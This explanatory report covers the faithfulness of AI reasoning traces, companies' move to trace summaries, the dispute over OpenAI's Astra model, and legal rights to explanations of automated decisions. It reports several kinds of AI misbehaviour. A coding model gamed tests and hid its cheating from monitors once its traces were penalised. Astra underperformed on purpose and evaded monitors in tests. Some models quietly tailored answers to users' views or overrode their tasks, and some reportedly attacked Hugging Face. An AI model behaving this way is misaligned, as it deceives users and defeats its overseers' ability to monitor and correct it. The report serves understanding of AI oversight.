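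Models often wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. In Dhoot's further tests with complex hints, no more than 30% of the answers that followed a hint concealed it, for any model and task. This is encouraging for now, but a model that writes out its work by habit could stop doing so as a result of training.

The argument is least reassuring for the questions people most often ask a chatbot. A model can probably recall, without writing any steps, that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, so the trace need not show the real basis of its answer.

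### Can an incomplete trace still be useful?

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares a reasoning trace to a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It argues that a trace can be useful for safety work even if it doesn't record every step, because models use it for planning and memory.

OpenAI's results support this. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), OpenAI studied a coding model that had learned to quit tests early and make its program appear to have passed. One of its reasoning traces contained the words "Let's hack." An AI monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases of this cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

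The benefit depends on how developers train the model. When OpenAI penalised another model for reasoning traces that contained plans to cheat, the model cheated less often but did not stop. It no longer wrote about cheating, and the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cases.

Traces are less useful for detecting a subtler influence, such as a user's political views. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences and looked for answers that matched them. An AI monitor then rated how far each answer seemed tailored to the user. It rated a tailored answer above an untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most 2 points. A slight preference can influence an answer without the kind of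 multi-step plan that may reveal cheating in a trace.

### Does it matter where a good argument came from?

Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on how its author found it. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar defence of AI explanations, that they can be useful even if they don't show how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might reach a diagnosis by matching the patient to cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The justification would be unfaithful, but a doctor could still use it to check the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues object that a good justification may encourage too much trust when the stakes are high, and may hide a systematic bias.

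The defence works for a proof because everything needed to check it is on the page, but medical advice can leave out the fact that matters most. The reader also has to be able to check the reasoning. Most participants in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues could not, and those who saw a reasoning trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Unfaithful reasoning matters little when the reader can check the steps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32 cm, and the model copies this figure without mentioning the hint. The displayed reasoning is misleading about where the 32 came from, but anyone who adds the three numbers gets 30 and finds the mistake.

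Checking the steps doesn't help when the question is about the model's behaviour. A manager might want to know whether a hiring system marked down an applicant because she was a woman. The trace could describe her experience accurately and still not show whether a man with the same CV would have scored higher. The manager could find out by submitting many pairs of identical CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Zaman and Srivastava also point to methods that find where a model represents race and gender and reduce their effect, even when the written reasoning never mentions them.

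A chatbot's displayed reasoning is more likely to leave out something that influenced the answer when the chatbot can read a user's files. In one of Gema and colleagues' scenarios, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the user's political views appear either in the message or in material the model retrieves, such as emails. For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to include the decision to tailor the answer when the views came from retrieved material. It was also less likely to include this decision when the model had to infer the views than when they were stated in a summary. The share of answers that matched the user's views with no such decision in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for retrieved material.

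Some of those matches may be coincidences, because each topic had only two sides. If emails influence a model less than direct messages do, a larger share of its matching answers will be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap. Instructing models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four.

A trace can also leave out the reason for a decision. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models overrode their assigned task. GPT-4o's traces typically discussed the documents' structure and never mentioned the override. Claude Sonnet's traces often replaced the task with a safety assessment, which would look responsible to a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction. Someone who asked for a faithful account of a source could receive an altered one without learning that the model had changed it, or why.

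In these cases, asking again is more informative than reading the trace closely. The patient can open a new chat and ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, without giving her opinion. If the answer changes, her opinion may have influenced the first one, though a single repeat can't rule out chance. If the answer stays the same, her opinion probably wasn't the cause, but the answer could still be wrong, so she should also check the leaflet.

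### How summaries can distort the reasoning

Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary instead of the full trace. The trace may omit something that influenced the answer, and the summary may then omit or change something in the trace. For example, if 70% of traces mention an influence and summaries keep half of those mentions, users see it only 35% of the time. The hint tests used full traces, so they don't measure what the summaries omit or change.

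*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares summaries from Claude models with the reasoning behind them. The full reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries, which the paper notes are typically written by a cheaper, less capable model. In one case, the model tentatively recalled a value and then calculated it correctly, but the summary presented the recalled value as definite before the point where the model had calculated it. Another summary left out all the mathematics and covered only the closing remarks about formatting the answer.

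These examples show that a summary can misrepresent even a faithful trace. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers searched for problem cases and checked them by hand. If the chatbot's trace contained "I think ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but I'm not sure" and the summary read "Confirmed that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin", the patient would lose the only sign that she should check.

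## How much of their reasoning do AI products show, and why?

A patient who asks a leading chatbot about ibuprofen and opens its reasoning panel will usually see a summary of the reasoning trace, which the company does not release in full. Another company's health app, built on the same model, may have no reasoning panel.

### What users see

In Anthropic's Claude app, a timer runs while the model works, and an expandable "Thinking" section appears above the answer. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, an undated help page that covers Claude Fable 5.2, clicking the section opens a summary of the model's reasoning. Occasionally the text stops with a message that the rest is unavailable, because Anthropic's safety systems flagged something in it as potentially harmful. Anthropic suggests that reading the section can help users verify how Claude reached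 its conclusion. This is optimistic, because the summary can distort the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning may itself be incomplete.

Developers who build apps on these models through a programming interface, or API, decide what their users see. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's guide to thinking in Gemini and Anthropic's *Thinking*, all three companies offer summaries of the reasoning, but developers have to request them, except with some older Claude models. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving the summaries out is that the answer starts to appear sooner.

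The guides are undated, so the last column below gives the newest model each one covers. The latest models from OpenAI and Google may work differently.

| Product | Full trace | Reasoning summary | Newest model covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app | No | Behind a click | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Claude API | No | On request for newer models | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI API | No | On request | GPT-5.5 |
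| Gemini API | No | On request | Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Some open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, show their full reasoning trace. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that run the model to return this trace unless a developer opts out. It adds that the models it runs itself will not show theirs in full "for the time being".

Developers pay for all of a model's reasoning, even when they can't read it. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a model generated 1,186 tokens (short pieces of text), of which 1,024 (86%) were hidden reasoning.

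The summaries vary in usefulness. Anthropic's guide includes one for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, with three lines of division that anyone can check. OpenAI's guide has one for a question about the capital of France. It runs to about 75 words, including a description of the answer as a well-known fact and a mention of possibly adding a hint of Parisian charm, but contains nothing to check. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that they often received empty summaries after requesting detailed ones.

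When Claude works through a long task with tools, it can also write progress updates, which are short notes on what it has found and what it will do next. Anthropic distinguishes these from reasoning because Claude writes them for the user. Source lists are also separate from reasoning, so a product can hide its reasoning and still link to a source such as a warfarin leaflet.

Users and developers can often choose how much a model thinks. The Claude app has effort levels from low to max, OpenAI's API has up to six levels and Gemini's has up to four. A higher setting makes the model reason more but does not reveal the full trace. Google's guide lists looking up a fact as an easy task that needs no thinking, and Claude can skip its thinking on simple requests, so there is no reasoning to summarise. These systems adjust their thinking to the complexity of a question, but a simple question can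 have high stakes. Whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is probably an easy question for a model, so a patient who asks it could get less reasoning than someone who asks about a logic puzzle.

Asking Claude to think aloud may not reveal its reasoning. Anthropic warns developers that six of its models, including Fable 5.2, might refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer, and tells them to read the summary of it instead. The warning doesn't cover ordinary requests for reasons, so a patient can still ask why two drugs are dangerous together. The justification she gets may be easier to check than a trace of the model's reasoning.

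### How summaries replaced full traces

OpenAI hid the reasoning trace of its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. DeepSeek R1 displayed its own in early 2025, and for a few months the practice seemed to be spreading. That February, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show its thinking "in raw form", partly so that users could understand and check its answers. It also listed drawbacks, including half-baked or misleading passages and the risk that the text would help people get round Claude's safeguards.

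Three months later, Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4. It told Axios that the change would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). Anthropic said at the time that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need a summary and that users who required full traces could contact its sales team. Its current guide states that no display setting returns the full trace.

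Google also replaced full reasoning with summaries that month in AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models. Developers complained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum. One wrote that the full reasoning had been "incredibly helpful for debugging" and added, "No one wants this." A developer quoted by VentureBeat had to guess why the model failed. Google's staff conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions.

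Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, defended the change in the same thread, saying that summaries were an improvement for the API, which had returned no reasoning for months. Some developers thought the answers had become worse, but he explained that the model still reasoned in full and the summary came afterwards. He also accepted that developers had good uses for full traces and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. The thread is evidence that some developers lost a working tool, but not that ordinary users missed the traces, because people who post in such threads tend to have strong opinions.

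### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

The most plainly commercial reason to hide reasoning is to prevent copying by rivals. A competitor can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's traces, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page about API restrictions that took effect for new accounts on 31 August 2026, describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic argues that the copies can gain abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. If so, the public also benefits from the secrecy, though the company benefits most. A company can't easily show the patient a trace while withholding it from a rival who poses as a patient. OpenAI's openness about gpt-oss is consistent with this reason, because the company gives that model away and has little left to protect from copying.

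In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company hid o1's trace mainly to protect it from "supervision pressure", and that copying was a secondary concern. If users could read every trace, some would complain about rude or alarming passages, and OpenAI would be tempted to train the model to write nicer ones. The model might then stop writing down its bad plans but still act on them, as happened in the cheating experiments that OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Hiding the trace makes it easier for OpenAI to avoid this training, so the trace remains more useful to the people and programs that monitor the model.

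This is a good reason not to train on traces, but showing a trace doesn't by itself change the model. A company could display traces and ignore complaints about them. Anthropic came close to this in February 2025, when it left its usual personality training out of Claude's thinking and warned users that the text might seem detached. Hiding the trace makes it easier to avoid training on it, and a separate model can write a polished summary without affecting the original. Users benefit only indirectly, if monitoring leads to safer models, and they have to trust the company to monitor.

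Full traces can also be hard to read. Subbarao Kambhampati, Palod's co-author on the exam experiment, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. His explanation for OpenAI's secrecy, which he called cynical, was that people would otherwise notice how incoherent the traces were. He also compared a summary to the cleaner solution a teacher shows the class after solving a problem with many false starts. That is a reason to offer a summary, but it doesn't require removing the full trace. In the exam experiment, people judged answers at least as well with full traces as with summaries.

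Harmful content is an even weaker reason to hide all of a model's reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking touched on subjects such as dangerous weapons, Anthropic planned to hide only the relevant part, and expected to do so rarely. Anthropic also worried that attackers could study the visible reasoning to defeat Claude's safeguards. Hiding selected passages is less likely to prevent that, because an ordinary passage might give attackers a clue.

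Google's main argument for summaries in the Gemini app was ease of use. Kilpatrick wrote that the share of users who read the full thoughts was "very small", though he gave no figure. The low click rates for source links make this believable. But a closed panel hardly affects people who ignore it, whether it contains a summary or the full trace, so ease of use can justify keeping the panel closed but not removing the full trace.

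Fear of copying and the wish to keep traces free of pressure can each explain why developers don't get full traces through the API. Both lead to the same product, so outsiders can't tell from the design which matters more to a company. Ease of use can't explain the restriction, since developers have asked for full traces and already pay for the text.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, did part of its reasoning outside written text, through a method called recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an ordinary model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which performs calculations, and writes the next piece of its trace. It then runs the longer text through all the layers again. With recurrent depth, the output of one block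 of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes anything.

The method lets a model do more work between one piece of text and the next. If a model has $L$ layers and a block of $k$ layers runs $r$ times, then

$$\text{Layers of calculation per piece of text} = L + k(r-1)$$

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a block of 20 runs four times. Each piece of text then goes through 120 layers of calculation instead of 60. If the block ran 40 times, the total would be 840. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI had not yet published the details of Astra's design when the dispute began. The method is attractive because it can reduce computing costs. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy.

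Much of the criticism was about what might come next. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, Redwood Research's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until its models' traces became useless for monitoring. Tech Brew reports that his colleague Ryan Greenblatt warned the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

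The critics had a recent example of why traces matter. In July, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' traces was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring traces, and he and his colleagues said the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. The decrease in monitorability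 was "substantial", according to Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage, though OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is reassuring about Astra's behaviour, but a model that hides its intentions better could also receive fewer flags.

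Both sides therefore accept that Astra's trace reveals less, but they disagree about the cause and the danger. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki blames three trends. Models increasingly mix reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He attributes the third trend to better initial training, but recurrent depth should also have this effect. The safety overview doesn't separate the two causes. Comparing otherwise identical models with and without the loops would show how much the architecture contributed.

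Pachocki also co-wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper called for developers to evaluate and report how well they can monitor their models' reasoning. OpenAI did report the decline, which is how outsiders know about it.

### What a user can get when the stakes are high

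Recurrent depth changes little on screen for users who see only a summary of the model's reasoning. But a summary can include only what the model wrote down, so if models write down less of their reasoning, even an accurate summary will reveal less.

A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may open the reasoning panel and find a few sentences, or nothing if the model answered without reasoning first. A higher effort setting might improve the answer, but she would still see a summary at most. An open-weight model could show her the whole trace, though the trace might leave out what determined the answer. She would do better to ask why the drugs interact and for a link to the leaflet, which she can check without seeing the trace. A hospital that wants to examine the full reasoning behind its chatbot's advice may have to give up the leading closed models.

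## When is an explanation owed, whatever the user prefers?

A loan officer who uses an AI system to assess borrowers may not care why it rated an applicant high risk, but the applicant may need the reason to correct a mistake, appeal or apply again. She doesn't see the system's output, so she gets an explanation only if the bank volunteers one or the law requires it.

Four such rules, two from the European Union and two from the United States, differ in what triggers them and who gets the explanation.

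| Rule | What triggers it | Who gets the explanation | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The person it concerns | The logic involved |
| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | A decision with such effects that relies on certain high-risk AI systems | The affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
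| US credit law | A refusal of credit, with or without AI | The applicant | The main reasons |
| US medical-device law | A company wants its software for clinicians to avoid regulation as a device | The clinician | The basis for the recommendation |

### An explanation the person can contest

The GDPR's articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The words "obtain an explanation" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but doesn't create rights. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the long academic dispute over whether a right to an explanation existed. France and Hungary wrote such a right into their national laws.

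The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, confirmed the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the agency had scored her, and it replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, but its profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but more than five years later CK was still trying to enforce that ruling.

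The agency could not avoid explaining on the grounds that the phone company had made the final decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

In CK's case, the Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data about them would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, one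 of the two forms that people in Ramon and colleagues' loan experiment liked about equally after a refusal.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected the rest of its method. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company making this argument must now show the disputed information to a court or regulator to assess.

### Does the AI Act's right apply yet?

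The GDPR's right helps less when a person makes the final decision, because it covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Article 86 also applies when a loan officer considers an AI rating and then decides for herself. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, affected people can ask for an explanation if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that built it.

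Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the courts and access to essential services, including credit scoring. Article 86 covers every entry on the list except critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right, so a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may limit its practical effect.

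On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect a week earlier postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment doesn't mention it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same.

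People may not be able to use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which the amendment doesn't suspend. The bank seems to have the better argument, because the Act's definition of high-risk relies on both the postponed rules and the list.

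Even if the applicant won, the delay of two other duties in the postponed sections would weaken her right. Until deployers have to tell people that they are using a high-risk system in decisions about them, she may not know that there is anything to ask about. And until developers have to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output, the bank may not know what to answer.

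The amended Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to a recital, this exemption also covers later units of the same model if one unit was on the market before those dates. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation. The recital is mostly about giving developers time, so a court might decide that the exemption doesn't remove an applicant's right to an explanation. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request wherever it applies.

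### Reasons for a refused applicant and for a doctor

Under US credit law, refusing credit triggers the duty to explain, whether or not the system used is high-risk. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, the applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. Saying only that the applicant missed the required score is not enough.

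The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a main reason even if it would puzzle the applicant. Like the EU Court, it recommends brevity, saying that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, though it doesn't tell her whether she would need to stay another six months or another six years.

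The medical rule protects the user instead. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Companies can choose to go through device regulation rather than meet this condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in its guidance that companies describe the software's logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing. The FDA also doubts that professionals can review much in an emergency.

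A doctor who can review the reasoning may still miss an error in it, as Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students showed. The exemption also gives the patient nothing directly, so she depends on the doctor to review the recommendation and pass on the reasons.

### Would a reasoning trace be enough?

If a bank used a language model to assess loans, sending rejected applicants the model's reasoning trace would probably fail the GDPR test in two ways. The trace could be too long and disorganised to count as concise and intelligible, and it might not describe the procedure "actually applied". A summary, or a justification the model wrote afterwards, would solve only the first problem.

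A faithful explanation matters more to the applicant than to the patient with the ibuprofen tablet, because the applicant wants to know what a particular system did with her data, and she can't look that up in a leaflet.

The bank could test the model instead of quoting its trace. Suppose the trace gives the applicant's low income as the reason for rejecting her. The bank could run her application, say, 100 times, then change one detail and run it another 100 times.

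| Change to the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Income 20% higher | 88 |
| Different postcode | 89 |
| No missed payments | 20 |

The missed payments mattered far more than the trace suggests. If the bank passed on the trace's explanation, the applicant might wait for a pay rise that would hardly help. She would also have no reason to check the missed payments, which might belong to someone else with the same name. The bank would help her more, and come closer to what the Court described, by telling her briefly that the missed payments were the main reason and that she would probably have got the loan without them. The test changes one detail at a time, so it can miss factors that matter only in combination, but it works even if the bank can't see the full trace.

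When a loan officer makes the final decision, even a perfectly faithful trace would be incomplete, because Article 86 requires an account of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The model finished its reasoning before the officer read the recommendation, so the trace can't show how she used it. The bank would need its own record of whether she followed the recommendation automatically, weighed it against other evidence or ignored it.

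Older explanation tools don't clearly satisfy the law either. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, some based on SHAP and others on counterfactual examples. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any method complied with the GDPR. How well an explanation seemed to comply depended closely on whether it helped people exercise their rights.

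The study drew on only nine questionnaires and six interviews, and the researchers assumed from the start that people need to understand a decision to contest it. The Court has since adopted much the same view. State and colleagues also warn that the company and the applicant may have different interests. A bank that can choose between several accurate explanations has little reason to pick the one that is easiest to challenge.

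### What an explanation adds to an appeal

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes three-hour workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed AI in settings such as job screening, credit scoring and law enforcement, and chose between systems that differed mainly in accuracy and in whether they offered explanations, a way to appeal or outside oversight.

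Participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They worried that it would apply its criteria rigidly, and wanted "negotiability", the researchers' term for being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. An applicant who missed payments because she was in hospital may accept that the bank's reason is accurate, but she still wants someone to read the hospital's letter and make an exception. A better explanation of the score wouldn't get her that exception.

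The scenarios were hypothetical, and several of the researchers worked at Google. The researchers did not report votes because the voting procedure varied between sessions. But the British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute had a similar result, with slightly more people choosing an appeals procedure than an explanation.

Explanations and appeals work best together. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. For many automated decisions, the GDPR also gives them the right to have a human step in, to put their case and to contest the result. Article 86 of the EU AI Act grants only the explanation. A recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but those rights have to come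 from other laws. US credit law similarly requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. A separate law lets applicants dispute errors in their credit reports, but neither law obliges a lender to reconsider just because an applicant has a good excuse.

### What the rules leave out

CK had a right to an explanation over a €10 phone contract, but none of the four rules entitles the patient with the ibuprofen tablet to reasons, though she has far more at stake. The duties to people like CK arise when an organisation uses its power to decide something about them. A chatbot that gives the patient bad advice hasn't made such a decision, because she decides whether to take the tablet.

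The same is true of most personal questions about law or money. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement or cash in a pension may have more at stake than many loan applicants, but she makes the decision herself. She isn't a deployer under the AI Act either, because the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

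The amendment left in place one protection that the AI Act gives chatbot users. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. This applies whatever the level of risk. The disclosure may remind the patient to be careful, but it gives her no reasons for the answer and no source to check.

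Patients can fall outside Article 86 even when a professional uses the AI. The article covers the uses in Annex III, which include triage in emergency care. Diagnostic software that is high-risk because it is a medical device comes under a different annex, so a patient whose doctor relied on it has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The doctor will usually have a professional duty to explain the treatment, but may not have to explain how the software reached its recommendation.

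Advice can also be hard to distinguish from a decision. If a benefits office uses AI to reject a woman's claim, she may be able to demand the reasons. If the office's chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. She then loses the same money, but the office has no refusal to explain.

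## How can a system recognise a high-stakes question?

Someone reading a novel and a patient can ask about ibuprofen and warfarin in identical words, so a system meant to treat them differently has to rely on other clues and will sometimes be wrong.

### The parts of a stake

Anthropic has published two lists of what makes a harm serious. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm as well as harm to people's autonomy, and weighs each by factors such as likelihood, scale and duration. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic wants its model to have, also lists whether the harm is reversible, whether the person at risk has consented and how vulnerable that person is.

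Both lists cover harm of every kind, including the harm a correct answer can do in the wrong hands. When the decision is only whether to explain an answer, the harm that matters comes from errors, and a system can estimate it in five parts:

- **Size.** A serious bleed is worse than a dull restaurant.
- **Reversibility.** A user can restore a deleted file from a backup, but not if there is no backup.
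- **Who bears it.** The patient can accept a risk for herself, but a carer who asks on her behalf would be accepting it for someone else.
- **Likelihood of action.** The novel reader won't take anything, whatever the answer is.
- **Likelihood of error.** This depends on the model and the question, and not on the user's situation.

The size of the harm, its reversibility and who bears it make up the stakes. Multiplying by the two likelihoods gives the expected harm:

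$$\text{Expected harm} = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{acted on if wrong}) \times \text{harm}$$

Suppose a restaurant recommendation is wrong 30% of the time, people follow 90% of the wrong ones, and each one they follow wastes $20. The expected harm is $5.40 per recommendation. Now suppose an answer about two drugs is wrong only 1% of the time, people follow half of the wrong answers, and the harm from following one is equivalent to $50,000. The expected harm is $250 per answer, about 46 times as much, even though the answer is 30 times less likely to be wrong. Measuring harm in dollars is crude because it equates a permanent injury with a large bill, so a designer might reasonably give irreversible harm extra weight.

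### Stakes are not uncertainty

A question can have high stakes and an easy answer, or low stakes and an answer that nobody is sure of.

| | The answer is very likely right | The answer may well be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | The capital of France, for a crossword | The plot of an obscure film, for a chat with friends |
| **High stakes** | Ibuprofen with warfarin, for someone about to take both | A newly approved drug with warfarin, for someone about to take both |

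A system needs to respond to both uncertainty and stakes. If it responded only to uncertainty, it would treat the patient's question like the crossword clue. Products that reason longer about harder questions have the same weakness. Responding only to stakes would also be inadequate, because the system would treat the two drug questions alike, even though the person asking about the new drug also needs to know how thin the evidence is.

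Estimating uncertainty also takes different information from estimating stakes. A system can gauge uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, but this doesn't show whether someone is about to act on the answer, for example by taking a tablet. Models can also be confidently wrong, so low uncertainty is a poor reason to ignore high stakes.

### Clues, and how they mislead

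| Signal | What it can suggest | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, such as medicine, law, money or safety | An error could do serious harm | The novel reader's question is about medicine too |
| Wording, such as urgency, the first person or a dose | Someone is about to act | People joke about serious problems and exaggerate small ones |
| Conversation history | Facts missing from the question, such as a prescription | The facts may be out of date or about somebody else |
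| The user's stated role | Who bears the harm, and who could check the answer | The system usually can't verify it |
| The action an AI agent is about to take | How large the harm is and whether it is reversible | The same command can be harmless in a test folder and ruinous elsewhere |
| The model's own uncertainty | The answer may be wrong | It is unrelated to the size of the harm |
| Signs of confusion | The user needs help | Someone with a dangerous misconception may not be confused |
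| The user's reply to a question | Whether anyone will act on the answer | Questions interrupt, and some people won't answer |

An agent's planned action is probably the most dependable of these signs of high stakes, because software can read it directly. For example, software can detect a planned transfer of $5,000 whatever tone the user took when requesting it. This sign isn't available for a chatbot that only gives advice, because it has no planned actions to check.

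Systems should be more cautious about stated roles. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a user who says they are a doctor and asks about maximum doses, and point out that Claude typically can't check such a claim. They are concerned with people who lie to obtain dangerous information. When a system explains an answer, the risk is instead that it leaves out something a patient needs because she said she was a nurse. A claimed role is therefore a safer reason to add technical detail than to remove a warning.

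In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) asked 66 people about moments when they had needed an explanation from software they had recently used. From the replies, they compiled 17 behaviours (such as going back and forth between pages), 8 system events and 14 emotions or physical reactions that could signal such a need. Timing also matters, since one wrong password may be a slip, but several suggest that the user is stuck. These self-reports don't show how often people do the same things without needing an explanation. The team had also tried to detect the need from biometric data such as skin conductance and blood pulse, but this was not yet reliable.

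Asking people whether they want an explanation has its own bias. Deters and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which users accept any explanation on offer because doing so seems to have no downside. Asking them to imagine what they might want produces guesses instead. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026) face a similar choice in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, which proposes explanations that adapt to the audience. A system may be unable to infer enough from people's behaviour, but stopping to question them disrupts the conversation.

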